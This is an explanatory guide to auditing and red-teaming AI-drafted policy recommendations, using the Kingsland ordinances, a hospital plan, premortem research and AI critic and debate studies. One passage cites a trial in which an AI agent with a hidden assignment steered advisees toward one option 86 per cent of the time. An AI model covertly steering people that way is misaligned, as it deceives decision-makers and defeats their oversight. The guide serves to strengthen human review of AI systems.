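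The procedure is harder to judge. The head of a local environmental group told Spell that Georgia law required a public hearing, which the city had not held. Spell asked ChatGPT to reword a reply "without sound[ing] like we broke the law". He later told Transformer that the city may not have needed a hearing, because the ordinance did not explicitly amend the zoning code. When the law is disputable like this, the auditor cannot settle the question by looking it up, but can record it and ask for a written legal opinion.

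US federal agencies face similar questions in court. National Law Review's *When the Auditor Is an Algorithm* explains that since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, judges decide for themselves whether an agency has acted within its legal authority. Courts also set aside rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Ascher writes that, in practice, they often examine a rule in detail for factual and logical errors.

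Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn rules made with AI, according to an August 2026 Bloomberg report by Stephen Lee quoted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Agencies must show reasoned decision-making, but people generally cannot understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. The report mentions that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to classify each public comment on a proposed rule as supportive, opposed or neutral.

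An AI-assisted rule is less vulnerable in court if officials can give sound reasons of their own, because the court can assess those reasons whoever wrote the first draft. The risk is greater when an agency relies on an AI output it cannot explain, for example when it cites public support based only on the software's count of comments. An auditor could test that count by having staff classify a random sample of the comments and comparing the results.

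Lawsuits may also be too rare to make agencies careful. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues that challengers would need to know which rules AI helped draft. Agencies do not disclose this for specific rules, and readers may not detect it from the text, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026).

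### Recording who reviewed what, and for how long

Spell told Transformer that "every single ordinance does get human review". The transcripts suggest that this review was sometimes very light. For the water rules, he typed a one-sentence request, and ChatGPT produced a draft and offered a fully formatted ordinance. Spell replied "yes" 40 seconds later. He also accepted a schedule of fees and a guide for staff and customers. The conversation lasted three minutes, and the council approved the package almost word for word two weeks later. When Hsieh asked the reason for a decision in a resolution suspending apartment construction, Spell answered that this was a question for GPT.

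The transcripts do not show what people read outside the chatbot. Gaddy said he had read the water ordinance before it went to the council, so at least one person with relevant knowledge reviewed it, but the wrong fee still got through. We also cannot infer from one unusually open official how common such light review is.

A useful log records who read which sections, how long they spent, what they questioned and what they changed. The time spent can be enough to show that a review was inadequate. A 3,000-word ordinance takes 15 minutes to read at 200 words a minute, so nobody can read it all carefully in three. AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) recommends that a reviewer make at least one documented edit, comment or sign-off. That standard is too low, because Kingsland would have met it when, by the institute's own account, it adopted an anti-discrimination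 policy from ChatGPT after changing only the contact details.

Asking reviewers to explain a few provisions without the chatbot would be more informative. Gaddy missed the mistaken annual fee when he read the whole ordinance, but recognized it as a mistake when a reporter asked about it.

### Closing the findings and preparing the file

For each finding, the auditor notes the rule or record that the text contradicts, how serious the problem is and who must deal with it. That person can correct the text, supply the missing evidence or, for a minor problem, accept the risk in writing. A serious problem should stop adoption until someone corrects it.

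Kingsland found problems with its data-centre ordinance after passing it. Eleven days after the vote, a businessman applied to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centres. News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) reports that in May the city said it still had to work out how the ordinance fitted its zoning regulations, and apologised for an "unintentional procedural oversight". The council then rescinded the ordinance and stopped accepting data-centre applications for a year.

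The official who decides on adoption needs the results in one file. A possible model comes from computer network management. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems with more authority should meet stricter requirements for evidence, independent checks, gradual introduction and reversal. The paper does not count this framework as evidence that the approach works, and public policy is harder to reverse than a network setting. Still, the list adapts easily to a policy file. The table applies it to the hospital's plan from the first section.

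| Part of the file | Entry for the stricter referral criteria |
|---|---|
| Proposed change | Accept 80 referrals a week instead of 100 |
| Preconditions | The managers may change the criteria, and family doctors have received the new ones |
| Completed checks | Sources, figures, legal basis and review log, with no open findings |
| Trial stage | Three months, with a weekly report on the waiting list |
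| Conditions for reversal | Anyone on the list waits longer than 18 weeks |
| Evidence | Referral and treatment records, prompts, drafts and calculations |

### Errors that leave no record

An audit is most reliable when the recommendation can be checked against a record. The journal issue did not contain the article, and the city code did not contain the zoning district. A careful person with the right document would have found these errors almost every time. These cases can't show what share of all errors audits find, because they became public only after someone noticed the errors.

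The hospital's file has no such errors. The prompt matches the managers' request, the hospital's records confirm the figures, and the calculation of 18 weeks is correct. Suppose a lawyer confirms the managers' authority, and two managers each spend an hour on the plan and can explain every number. The wait stays at 18 weeks during the trial, so the condition for reversal never applies, and the file passes every item.

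The plan contains no claim about what will happen to the 20 patients refused each week, so the auditor has nothing about them to trace or recompute. Even the condition for reversal covers only patients on the list.

### Auditing the choice of goal

An auditor can also examine the goal when there is a standard to judge it by. In the humanities case, that standard was the constitutional protection of free speech and equal treatment. A legal audit could have raised the same objection before anyone used ChatGPT.

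There may be no such standard for a waiting-time target, so the hospital would have to write its own criteria, preferably before it sees any plan. The next table applies four possible criteria to doing nothing, the stricter referral rules, and the evening clinics that take nurses from another ward.

| Criterion | Do nothing | Stricter criteria | Evening clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone referred gets treatment within 18 weeks | Fail | Fail | Pass |
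| The hospital treats at least as many patients as now | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The hospital accepts at least as many referrals as now | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Other wards keep their staff | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The first criterion counts everyone referred instead of everyone on the list, so it reveals the refusals. But it does not show that doing nothing is better, because all new patients would then wait longer than 18 weeks. The third criterion would also rule out a sensible plan to send some patients to a physiotherapist instead. Only the fourth reveals the staffing problem at the evening clinics.

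An auditor could check any of these criteria within a day, but nothing in the hospital's records would prompt anyone to write the criteria about refused patients or other wards.

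## Red-team review by people

A red-team review relies on what its members know about how plans go wrong, so it can raise problems that appear in no record.

Red-teaming a plan means challenging it, but AI developers usually use the term for attacking a model with hostile prompts, for example to see whether it will explain how to make explosives. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to the US military, which used red teams in the 1960s to model how the Soviet Union would behave. A model that refuses every hostile prompt can still recommend that a hospital turn away a fifth of its patients, and the people who review that plan need to know about hospitals.

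### Choosing the reviewers

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) is a guide to challenging plans, intended for civilian departments as well as the armed forces. It defines red teaming as the "independent application" of structured, creative and critical thinking to help someone make a better decision. Independent reviewers did not write the plan, so they have no stake in its success and can question things its writers take for granted.

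The ministry suggests a team of four to eight people, ideally six. A smaller team lacks variety, and in a larger one each member tends to contribute less. Some members should be experts in the subject and others good analysts who know little about it. The hospital might choose a family doctor, an emergency nurse, a waiting-list clerk and a member of a patients' group. It could add an accountant and a school admissions officer, who would know how people behave when places are scarce.

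A senior sponsor sets the question and authorizes the team to see the relevant documents. If the managers ask whether anyone on the list will wait longer than 18 weeks, the team may simply confirm that nobody will. The managers would learn more by asking what could go wrong, and for whom, if the hospital adopted the plan.

Outside teams are slow to set up, and the people who wrote the plan may resent them. Partly for these reasons, the UK Ministry of Defence now puts more emphasis on a "red team mindset", in which staff use quick versions of the techniques in their everyday work. This takes fewer resources, but the reviewers are much less independent. The ministry acknowledges that people find it hard to argue against their own plan, and recommends asking a colleague who had little to do with writing it to do so.

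Reviewers also need some independence from the AI system that wrote the recommendation. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which an AI agent had a hidden assignment to favour one option, and the people it advised chose that option 86 per cent of the time. The paper does not mention how many would have chosen it anyway. Reviewers can reduce the risk of being steered by writing down their first objections before they ask the AI system to explain its plan.

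### Listing the assumptions

The team first lists what the plan takes for granted. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, words such as "typically" and "experience has shown" often indicate an unstated assumption. Reviewers ask what evidence supports each assumption, when it might be false and what would then have to change. They rate it as supported, caveated or unsupported. At the hospital, the result might look like this:

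| Assumption | Evidence | Rating | Consequence if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital can treat 80 patients a week | A year of treatment records | Supported | The wait exceeds 18 weeks |
| Family doctors will apply the criteria as written | They have received the criteria but not used them | Caveated | More than 80 patients a week join the list |
| Refused patients can manage without the hospital | None | Unsupported | Some become seriously ill |

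To find the last assumption, someone has to ask what would need to be true for the plan to be acceptable. A search for telltale words would miss it, because the plan never mentions the refused patients.

### Taking other people's point of view

The UK Ministry of Defence suggests listing perhaps 20 or 30 people and groups who could affect the plan or be affected by it. The team estimates how far they each support the plan and how much power they have to help or block it, then concentrates on the powerful ones.

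The ministry's method suits an organisation that wants its plan to succeed, but it is a poor way to look for side effects. The refused patients would oppose the plan and have little power, so a team using this method would class them as "not critical to the outcome". A team looking for harm should rank groups by how much they could lose.

The team should also consider who might exploit the rule. Military planners do this with a red cell, a team that takes the viewpoint of an adversary or another important party. The ministry recommends choosing members who know the adversary well and keeping them apart from the planners so they have no inside information.

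Some people would benefit from getting round the hospital's criteria, even if they wish it no harm. Once family doctors learned which symptoms got a patient accepted, some would describe borderline cases in those terms. If this brought in 10 extra patients a week, the list would grow by 520 in a year, to 1,960, and the wait would reach 24.5 weeks. The plan would then miss even its stated goal, and patients whose doctors described them accurately would be at a disadvantage.

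The Stimson Center's *Hybrid AI and Human Red Teams* proposes this kind of exercise for every US technology policy before the government issues it. One of its examples is the US restrictions on exports of advanced semiconductors. China responded by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, which chip makers need. The article argues that a team of people and AI systems could have predicted this, but it makes that claim in hindsight. It doesn't describe any test in which a team predicted the response from the draft policy alone.

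### The premortem

In a premortem, the team assumes that the plan has already failed and explains why. Klein recommends it in *Performing a Project Premortem* as a way to make people feel safe voicing their doubts. In the UK Ministry of Defence's version, the team decides what the failure looks like, names its immediate causes, and then traces each cause back to a decision in the plan.

For example, the hospital's team might imagine that a refused patient has died of a treatable illness. The immediate cause is that the patient reached the emergency department too late. The family doctor had noticed the symptoms getting worse but had no way to send the patient back to the hospital, because the plan limited referrals to 80 a week without saying what should happen to anyone above the limit. The hospital's managers control that decision, so the team can stop looking for earlier causes. The managers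 could add an urgent route for refused patients whose condition changes, though it would use some of the 80 places.

In Klein's version, everyone first works alone, listing reasons for the failure, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They then take turns reading one aloud. *The premortem*, an online guide to the method, retells Klein's story of a military software project. A team member who had been silent said the software would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers knew of a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it.

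Klein has the project manager read first, while the ministry generally wants senior people to speak last. Writing the lists beforehand makes the order matter less, but a junior employee may still skip an item that contradicts what the manager just said.

### Reading a bill as a hostile enforcer

Reviewers can apply the same approach to a legal text. In 2024, California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill that required developers of the largest AI models to take "reasonable care" to avoid critical harms. Neil Chilson, a lawyer and computer scientist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, examined it in *Red Teaming AI Legislation*. He considered which clauses could be stretched and who would have a motive to stretch them, including a disgruntled employee, a competing company, an ambitious prosecutor and an official who wanted to stop AI development.

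In the prosecutor's scenario, a security company uses an AI tool to check a software update, and the update stops millions of computers in California from starting. The damage comes to $400 million, and one person suffers kidney damage when a home dialysis machine fails. The bill set a threshold of $500 million for some critical harms, but another clause covered grave harms of "comparable severity". The prosecutor argues that $400 million is comparable and that the accident itself shows a lack of reasonable care. The prosecutor mainly targets the developer of the underlying AI model, because it has more money than the small firm that built the tool.

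The hostile official would use a different clause of the bill, which required developers to send the state a copy of their safety protocol but not to get the state's approval. The official could open an investigation as soon as the protocol arrived, and perhaps get a court order halting development until the investigation ended.

These findings are useful because they identify a clause, a person who would exploit it and the steps that person would take. A drafter could respond by narrowing the words "comparable severity", or by explaining why a court would reject the prosecutor's reading. Chilson counters the second response by arguing that a court might never rule on that reading, because many companies settle to avoid expensive litigation.

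Chilson openly opposed the bill, which gave him a strong motive to find flaws but also to exaggerate them. Both scenarios concern excessive enforcement. Someone more worried about dangerous AI would have looked for ways a developer could comply on paper and still release an unsafe model. Chilson mentions an auditor who wants to keep a client happy but does not develop that scenario. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, so nobody can compare these predictions with actual enforcement.

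### Confidence and real flaws

Several premortem experiments measured people's confidence in a plan. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), 178 university students assessed a plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak under five conditions. According to *The premortem*, confidence fell about twice as much after a premortem as after listing pros and cons or only cons. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

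Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident. The students all judged the same plan, so the experiment could not show whether a premortem would reduce confidence in a good plan just as much.

Later studies found similar effects on confidence but less evidence of other benefits. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott gave 53 students a university's plan for having people change their email passwords after a possible security breach. Confidence fell more among students who imagined the plan failing than among those who imagined it succeeding or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, the effect on confidence did not differ significantly between students who did the premortem in a group and those who did it alone.

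Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, in *Problems with Premortems*, studied 2,345 people in four experiments on basketball predictions, fantasy football, health goals and anagrams. A premortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. It also made people more likely to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, but no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

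These people were predicting their own success, so they had a reason to protect their pride. Outside reviewers have less reason to, but planners who run their own premortem might well blame the weather too. It may help to trace every cause back to a decision in the plan, as the ministry advises, though Gandhi and colleagues did not test this.

The evidence on performance is more encouraging. In one experiment, 52 Army cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises, half with a premortem and half with a standard military evaluation of the plan. With the premortem, teams committed fewer fouls, were less likely to fixate on one approach, and took no longer to plan or carry out the exercises. Follow-up experiments compared the premortem with imagining a worst-case scenario. The two methods produced similar numbers of reasons for failure among 72 people evaluating their group's plan for an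 engineering task, but the premortem produced more among 82 people evaluating a more complex and unfamiliar plan.

*The premortem* describes the most direct evidence on real flaws, a 2016 experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. Some teams used ordinary brainstorming and others used a premortem. A panel of senior academics scored the risks without knowing which method each team had used, and counted those that scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility.

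The premortem teams found significantly more of these risks and were better at identifying the rare, serious problems that had occurred in the historical case behind the exercise. Because those problems actually happened, finding them is stronger evidence than a high score from a panel. But the experiment used only one case, a torpedo project, which affects fewer groups than most public policies do.

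EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US nuclear facilities, reviewed 39 premortems carried out at the Savannah River Site over almost eight years. Its conclusion was favourable, but the reviewers were practitioners who were recommending the method to others.

### The 30 per cent claim

Supporters of the premortem often say that it improves people's ability to identify reasons for future outcomes by 30 per cent. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) repeats the figure, citing Klein and a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. Klein's article, first published in Harvard Business Review (2007), described an improvement in the ability to "correctly identify" reasons.

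*The premortem* reports that people in the 1989 study gave about 30 per cent more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had definitely happened than when they imagined it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons, including whether they were correct.

The 1989 result is consistent with a premortem either raising or lowering a reviewer's precision. Suppose a reviewer who would normally list 10 flaws, 6 of them real, lists 13 after a premortem. If the 3 extra ones are false alarms, precision falls from 60 to 46 per cent and recall stays the same. If all 3 are real, precision rises to 69 per cent.

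### Testing reviewers with planted flaws

An organisation can estimate its reviewers' recall by planting flaws in a plan. If a hospital plants five and its team finds four, the measured recall is 80 per cent. Five flaws are too few for a precise estimate, because a team with only a 50 per cent chance of finding each one would still find at least four about 19 per cent of the time.

Some industries routinely test their reviewers with planted cases. Pistillo and colleagues describe how the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport X-ray screens to measure how often staff notice them. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't. Pistillo and colleagues propose similar tests for people who check the work of AI agents inside AI companies, and say that no company has published one. They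 also warn that such tests probably overstate how well people do in practice, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

A side effect is harder to plant than an arithmetic error, because someone must think of it first. Pistillo and colleagues also suggest giving decision-makers whole proposals with deliberate flaws and measuring how many they reject. The hospital could try this with the plan to move patients to a second list named "pending review", as long as someone was ready to withdraw the plan if the managers approved it.

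### Estimating missed flaws from overlap

Another method needs no planted flaws. Two reviewers examine the same plan separately, and someone compares their lists. Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 real flaws and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, or half. If that reviewer finds half of all flaws, the 10 must be half of the total:

12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20.

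Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so an estimated 4 remain and their combined recall is 80 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the first reviewer found it. That is rarely true. If both reviewers are surgeons who never see refused patients, they will both miss every flaw that concerns those patients. Suppose there are 10 such flaws on top of the other 20. Neither reviewer's list would change, so the estimate would still be 20, but the plan would have 30 flaws and the true recall would be 53 per cent.

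The estimate can also be too low when some flaws are merely harder to see than others. In the next example, each reviewer has a 90 per cent chance of finding each obvious flaw and a 10 per cent chance of finding each subtle one.

| | Obvious | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flaws | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Average number each reviewer finds | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Average number both find | 8.1 | 0.3 | 8.4 |

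With these averages, the estimated total is 12 × 12 ÷ 8.4, or about 17 flaws. The reviewers have found about 16 and missed 24, but the estimate implies that they missed only one. Their lists overlap mainly because both contain the obvious flaws.

Reviewers with different specialities can make the estimate of total flaws too high. If a lawyer finds 12 flaws and a nurse finds 10, with only one in common, the estimate is 120. False alarms also distort the estimate, as does discussion between reviewers before they finish their lists. When reviewers have similar training and experience, it is safest to treat the estimate as a minimum.

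### Red-teaming for show

Feffer and colleagues examined six public red-teaming exercises on AI models, including GPT-4 and Bing Chat. The organisers differed on what red-teaming involved, who should take part and what to publish. Only half released examples of the harmful behaviour they found. In one exercise, testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater", which reassures people without doing much to protect them. They acknowledge that companies may do better work in private.

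Much of this criticism also applies to reviews of plans. A department could say it had red-teamed a policy whether six outsiders spent a week on it or one of the policy's authors spent ten minutes arguing against it. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that a half-hearted challenge can leave people more confident in a bad plan, because they believe someone has tested it.

Feffer and colleagues offer a list of questions for organisers of red-team exercises to answer, and do not conclude that organisations should abandon the practice. The questions to answer beforehand include which risks the exercise covers, what would count as success and what blind spots the team may have. Afterwards, organisers should explain who will see the report, who must fix each problem and how anyone will know that the fix works. Publishing the answers would let outsiders distinguish a serious review from a token one,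 but they would still need something like a planted-flaw test to learn how much the reviewers miss.

Even a productive review may change little. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams with 68 members on year-long projects. On average, teams listed 17.8 reasons why their game might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent failure. Excessive complexity was one of the main concerns, but few teams simplified their designs. People may be reluctant to act on a finding when the fix means giving up something they want.

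The ministry expects the sponsor to be ready to act on the findings. The sponsor could also answer each finding in writing before adoption, as with an audit, and let the red team comment on the answers. If the hospital's managers wrote that family doctors would look after the refused patients, the family doctor on the team could reply that nobody had consulted family doctors about this.

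## AI systems as critics of a recommendation

A good red team takes time to assemble, and the hospital may not know a family doctor who has an afternoon free. An AI critic can read the plan immediately, and as often as needed. It will usually list several objections, but it is hard to decide which of them to believe.

### A single critic

In the simplest arrangement, one AI system writes the recommendation, and a second system, or a fresh session of the first, receives the text and the stated goal and lists flaws. For each flaw, it identifies the passage and the harm it could cause. A person then checks each objection and decides whether to change the recommendation.

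A manager at the hospital could reread the plan to confirm that it makes no provision for refused patients. If the critic also predicted 200 extra emergency visits a year, the manager would have to find out where that number came from.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a judge that is weaker than the system it is judging. A strong model solved a problem and defended its answer, a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the judge read only the defence. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles.

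The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The score combines precision and recall separately for right and wrong answers, then averages the two results. This penalises a judge that approves everything. If 70 of 100 answers were right, such a judge would be correct 70 per cent of the time but score only 41 per cent.

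In the three successful pairings, the judge accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. Elasky and colleagues found that two conditions set these pairings apart. The critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the unsuccessful pairings, the judge did much less of its own checking once a critic was involved. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers acknowledge, but the second condition is a useful warning to officials against pasting a critic's objections into a briefing unchecked.

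Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. One independent critique gave most of the benefit and cost less.

### The Estonian gambling tax

Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, wanted to lower the tax on remote gambling in stages from 6 to 4 per cent. ERR News' *Finance minister, Eesti 200 MP blame officials for online casino tax mixup* traces an error in the bill. According to Tanel Tein, a leading MP on the bill, a comment from the finance ministry in September 2025 added the term "skill games", which narrowed the tax to those games. A correction in November removed the term, but it reappeared in the version for the second reading. The finance minister, Jürgen Ligi, blamed parliament and said the bill had skipped the usual rounds of approval.

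The Riigikogu passed the faulty act, *Hasartmänguseaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seadus* (2025), on 3 December, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Online casinos, which offer games of chance, no longer owed the tax.

According to РБК's *В Эстонии для онлайн-казино случайно отменили налоги из-за опечатки*, a Russian report based on Estonian coverage, a lawyer at a gambling company found the error after the law had taken effect. Luukas Ilves, a former senior official for digital policy, read about it in the news, gave the existing law and the amendment to the AI models Claude and Gemini, and asked whether the texts contained inconsistencies. Both models found the problem immediately. ERR News' *Estonian prime minister recommends parliament use AI to check bills* dates Ilves's post about the test to Monday, 12 January, and the release of a purpose-built tool to that Wednesday.

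A person discovered the error in a law already in force, before the tool existed. These dates rule out Stokel-Walker's account that the tool flagged the error in draft legislation.

On 10 February the Riigikogu passed *Hasartmängumaksu seaduse muutmise seadus* (2026), which deletes one word from the tax law and took effect on 1 March. The finance ministry estimated that without the error the state could have collected €4 million in the first months of the year, according to ERR News' *Casinos voluntarily pay €500,000 in donations after tax error*. That is €2 million a month over January and February, the figure most accounts give.

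Ilves's test suggests that a critic could have caught the mistake in November, but Ilves already knew that the law contained an inconsistency when asking for one. A parliamentary clerk would have to run the same check on every bill, including those with nothing seriously wrong. The tool Apsakaleidja ("mistake finder") checks all drafts on the parliament's website for problems such as inconsistent terms, broken references, arithmetic errors and impossible dates. According to Assodigitale's *Estonia scopre un vuoto fiscale sui casinò online grazie a un prototipo*, it rated 102 of the 112 bills it listed (91 per cent) as high risk. Such a rating gives a committee little help in deciding which bill to read first.

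Ilves admits in *From Slip-Up to Solution*, an interview about the tool, that some of the "high risk" findings are pedantic. The early version also read only the draft bills, while the original test had included the existing law. Even so, officials told Ilves they had used the tool to find and correct new slips in bills they were working on.

The gambling error was of a known type, in which the text contradicts what parliament meant to do. Ligi also objected to the tax cut itself because the ministry's forecasts showed that it would reduce revenue, and correct wording would not have answered that objection.

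### A debate before a human judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. At the hospital, one system would argue for adopting the stricter criteria and the other against. Each would write an opening argument, then read and answer its opponent's arguments for a fixed number of rounds. A manager would then read the exchange and decide. Ideally, each system would expose its opponent's errors, so the manager wouldn't have to find them alone.

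Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people across five experiments. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. Each person chose a statement, read a debate about it between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the people began with a mistaken belief about the general subject.

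After a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, but more than four in ten people still chose the false statement. Combining several people's answers and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussing the debate in groups afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

Accuracy did not improve when people could question a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements. It went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change small enough to be chance. An official who questions the chatbot that wrote a plan is in a similar position. However, the result may understate how much advisers can help, because the researchers assigned the model a side, and it defended the false statement as often as the true one. Elasky and colleagues avoided this problem by letting each model defend the answer it had reached.

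Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model gave mixed results. After a debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 per cent, while that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so they had little to gain. An organisation that wanted to automate the whole review would therefore have to test the specific model it used as judge.

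### Reviewers who have already seen the AI's answer

The people in Carro's debates did not know which statement the AI system would have chosen. An official who reviews a recommendation does know, and usually believes the system is right most of the time. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people in this position.

In the first study, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions with help from GPT-4, which was right on 75 per cent of them. The participants knew that it was usually but not always correct. Half of them first read GPT-4's arguments for both answers, and then everyone could question it freely. In the second study, people read longer answers from GPT-4 and researched them online, some with the model's guidance on how to check its claims.

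Neither method gave an overall advantage, but reading arguments for both sides improved accuracy on the questions GPT-4 had got wrong. The online research made people more confident in the answers, including the incorrect ones.

A method can help with wrong answers and still show no overall benefit if it does slightly worse on right answers, which are more common. If the AI system is wrong a quarter of the time, a gain of 10 percentage points on those questions adds 2.5 points overall, and a loss of about 3.3 points on the other questions cancels it. A hospital might accept that trade, since adopting a harmful plan can do much more harm than delaying a good one. It could ask for the cases for and against the plan before its managers begin to question the system.

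### Why a policy has no answer key

All these experiments used questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell whether a critic or a debate had helped. A program passes or fails its tests, a puzzle has one correct solution, and Carro and colleagues wrote each pair of statements so that one was true. No outside experts checked their statements, so a few may be wrong.

People reviewing a policy recommendation rarely have a known correct answer to check it against. Its effects have not happened yet, and some depend on choices that nobody has made, such as how family doctors will describe borderline patients. Even a year after adoption, the managers would see only what happened under the new criteria and would have to estimate what would have happened without them. They might agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether refusing 1,040 people a year is acceptable. Elasky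 and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to questions that a computer cannot check.

Some questions raised in a critique have definite answers. For example, anyone can check whether the plan gives refused patients a way back. Forecasting whether emergency admissions will rise requires data or a simulation, and the managers have to decide whether the refusals are fair. A critic that labels its objections as factual claims, forecasts or value judgments makes them easier to check, and an official is less likely to dismiss a factual error as a matter of opinion.

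### Simulated stakeholders

A critic can also take the part of someone whom the plan affects. RAND, an American research organisation, tried this in 2025, and its researcher John Hollywood describes the method in RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025). The prompt states the policy's objectives, the available resources, the risks to reduce and the needs of several virtual stakeholders. The language model then repeats four steps:

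1. It drafts a set of policy provisions.
2. It assesses the draft from each stakeholder's point of view and suggests changes.
3. It accepts the changes that improve how well the draft meets the requirements overall.
4. It writes a new draft, which the virtual stakeholders assess in turn.

At the hospital, a virtual family doctor might ask for the urgent route from the premortem, with five of the 80 weekly places, and a virtual patient on the waiting list might object to losing those places. The model would then have to decide whether the change was an improvement overall, but the managers might prefer to decide that themselves.

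RAND used the method in a very small pilot to write a strategy for reducing violent crime. Hollywood, who was involved in the pilot, reports that the result was much more detailed and better aligned with evidence than a strategy the model wrote on request, but considers such drafts suitable only for starting a discussion. RAND's *The Well-Tempered AI Assistant for Policy Processes* (2025) likewise presents the work as a first step.

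An incomplete list of stakeholders can do the same harm as the town council's incomplete goal. If the list omits the refused patients, the final draft may be worse for them than the first draft, but it could look safer because it comes with a record of satisfied stakeholders.

Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, kept people in charge of the discussion. Their tool transcribed a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability as it happened and simulated comments from relevant groups who were absent. Participants and facilitators found that it sparked new discussions. For a reviewer looking for side effects, that may be enough, because a simulated objection only has to make somebody ask a real family doctor. It is poor evidence of what family doctors think. (Using simulated people to forecast a policy's effects demands much more accuracy.)

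### Errors that models share

A second critic is most useful when it notices what the first one misses. Suppose two critics each miss a certain kind of flaw 30 per cent of the time. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss it only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of the time. If they always miss it together, the figure stays at 30 per cent and the second critic adds nothing. In general, the probability that both miss it is

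q² + ρq(1 − q),

where q is how often each critic misses the flaw and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With q = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, both miss it 19.5 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as the first calculation suggests. Such errors are called correlated. They also mislead anyone who estimates the number of missed flaws from the overlap between two lists.

Models from different developers can share errors too. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide a national social budget among 12 areas. Each model produced six budgets for Spain and six for Germany, making 48 in all. The prompts stated the total budget and the country's main problems, which for both countries included an ageing population.

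The models gave pensions an average of 15.3 per cent in Spain and 14.1 per cent in Germany. In actual European social spending, pensions get about 40 to 45 per cent. With Spain's budget of $390 billion, that means about $60 billion instead of at least $156 billion. The highest average, Claude's for Spain, was 25.6 per cent. The models also gave housing about four times its usual share and employment about twice its usual share. Claude and DeepSeek, one American and one Chinese, produced the most similar budgets of any pair.

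Part of the pension gap arises because the models also had to fund education, justice and the environment, which the published reference shares do not list. But those areas would have had to take about 62 per cent of the Spanish budget to shrink a 40 per cent pension share to 15.3 per cent. A government might choose to spend less on pensions than it does now, so a departure from current spending is not necessarily a mistake. It is still odd that four models cut pensions so deeply when the prompt mentions ageing.

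Suppose DeepSeek, which gave Spanish pensions 16.4 per cent of its budget, reviews GPT-4o's draft, which gave them 7.9 per cent. If DeepSeek judged the draft by its own preferences, it might recommend doubling pension spending. The official would see a sharp disagreement and a large correction, but pensions would still receive less than half their usual share. The budget experiment tested only drafting, however, and a model may detect a mistake in review that it would make when drafting. The critics in Elasky's experiment did help to catch wrong answers from their own model, but on problems where a counterexample could show that an answer was wrong.

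### Making critics less alike

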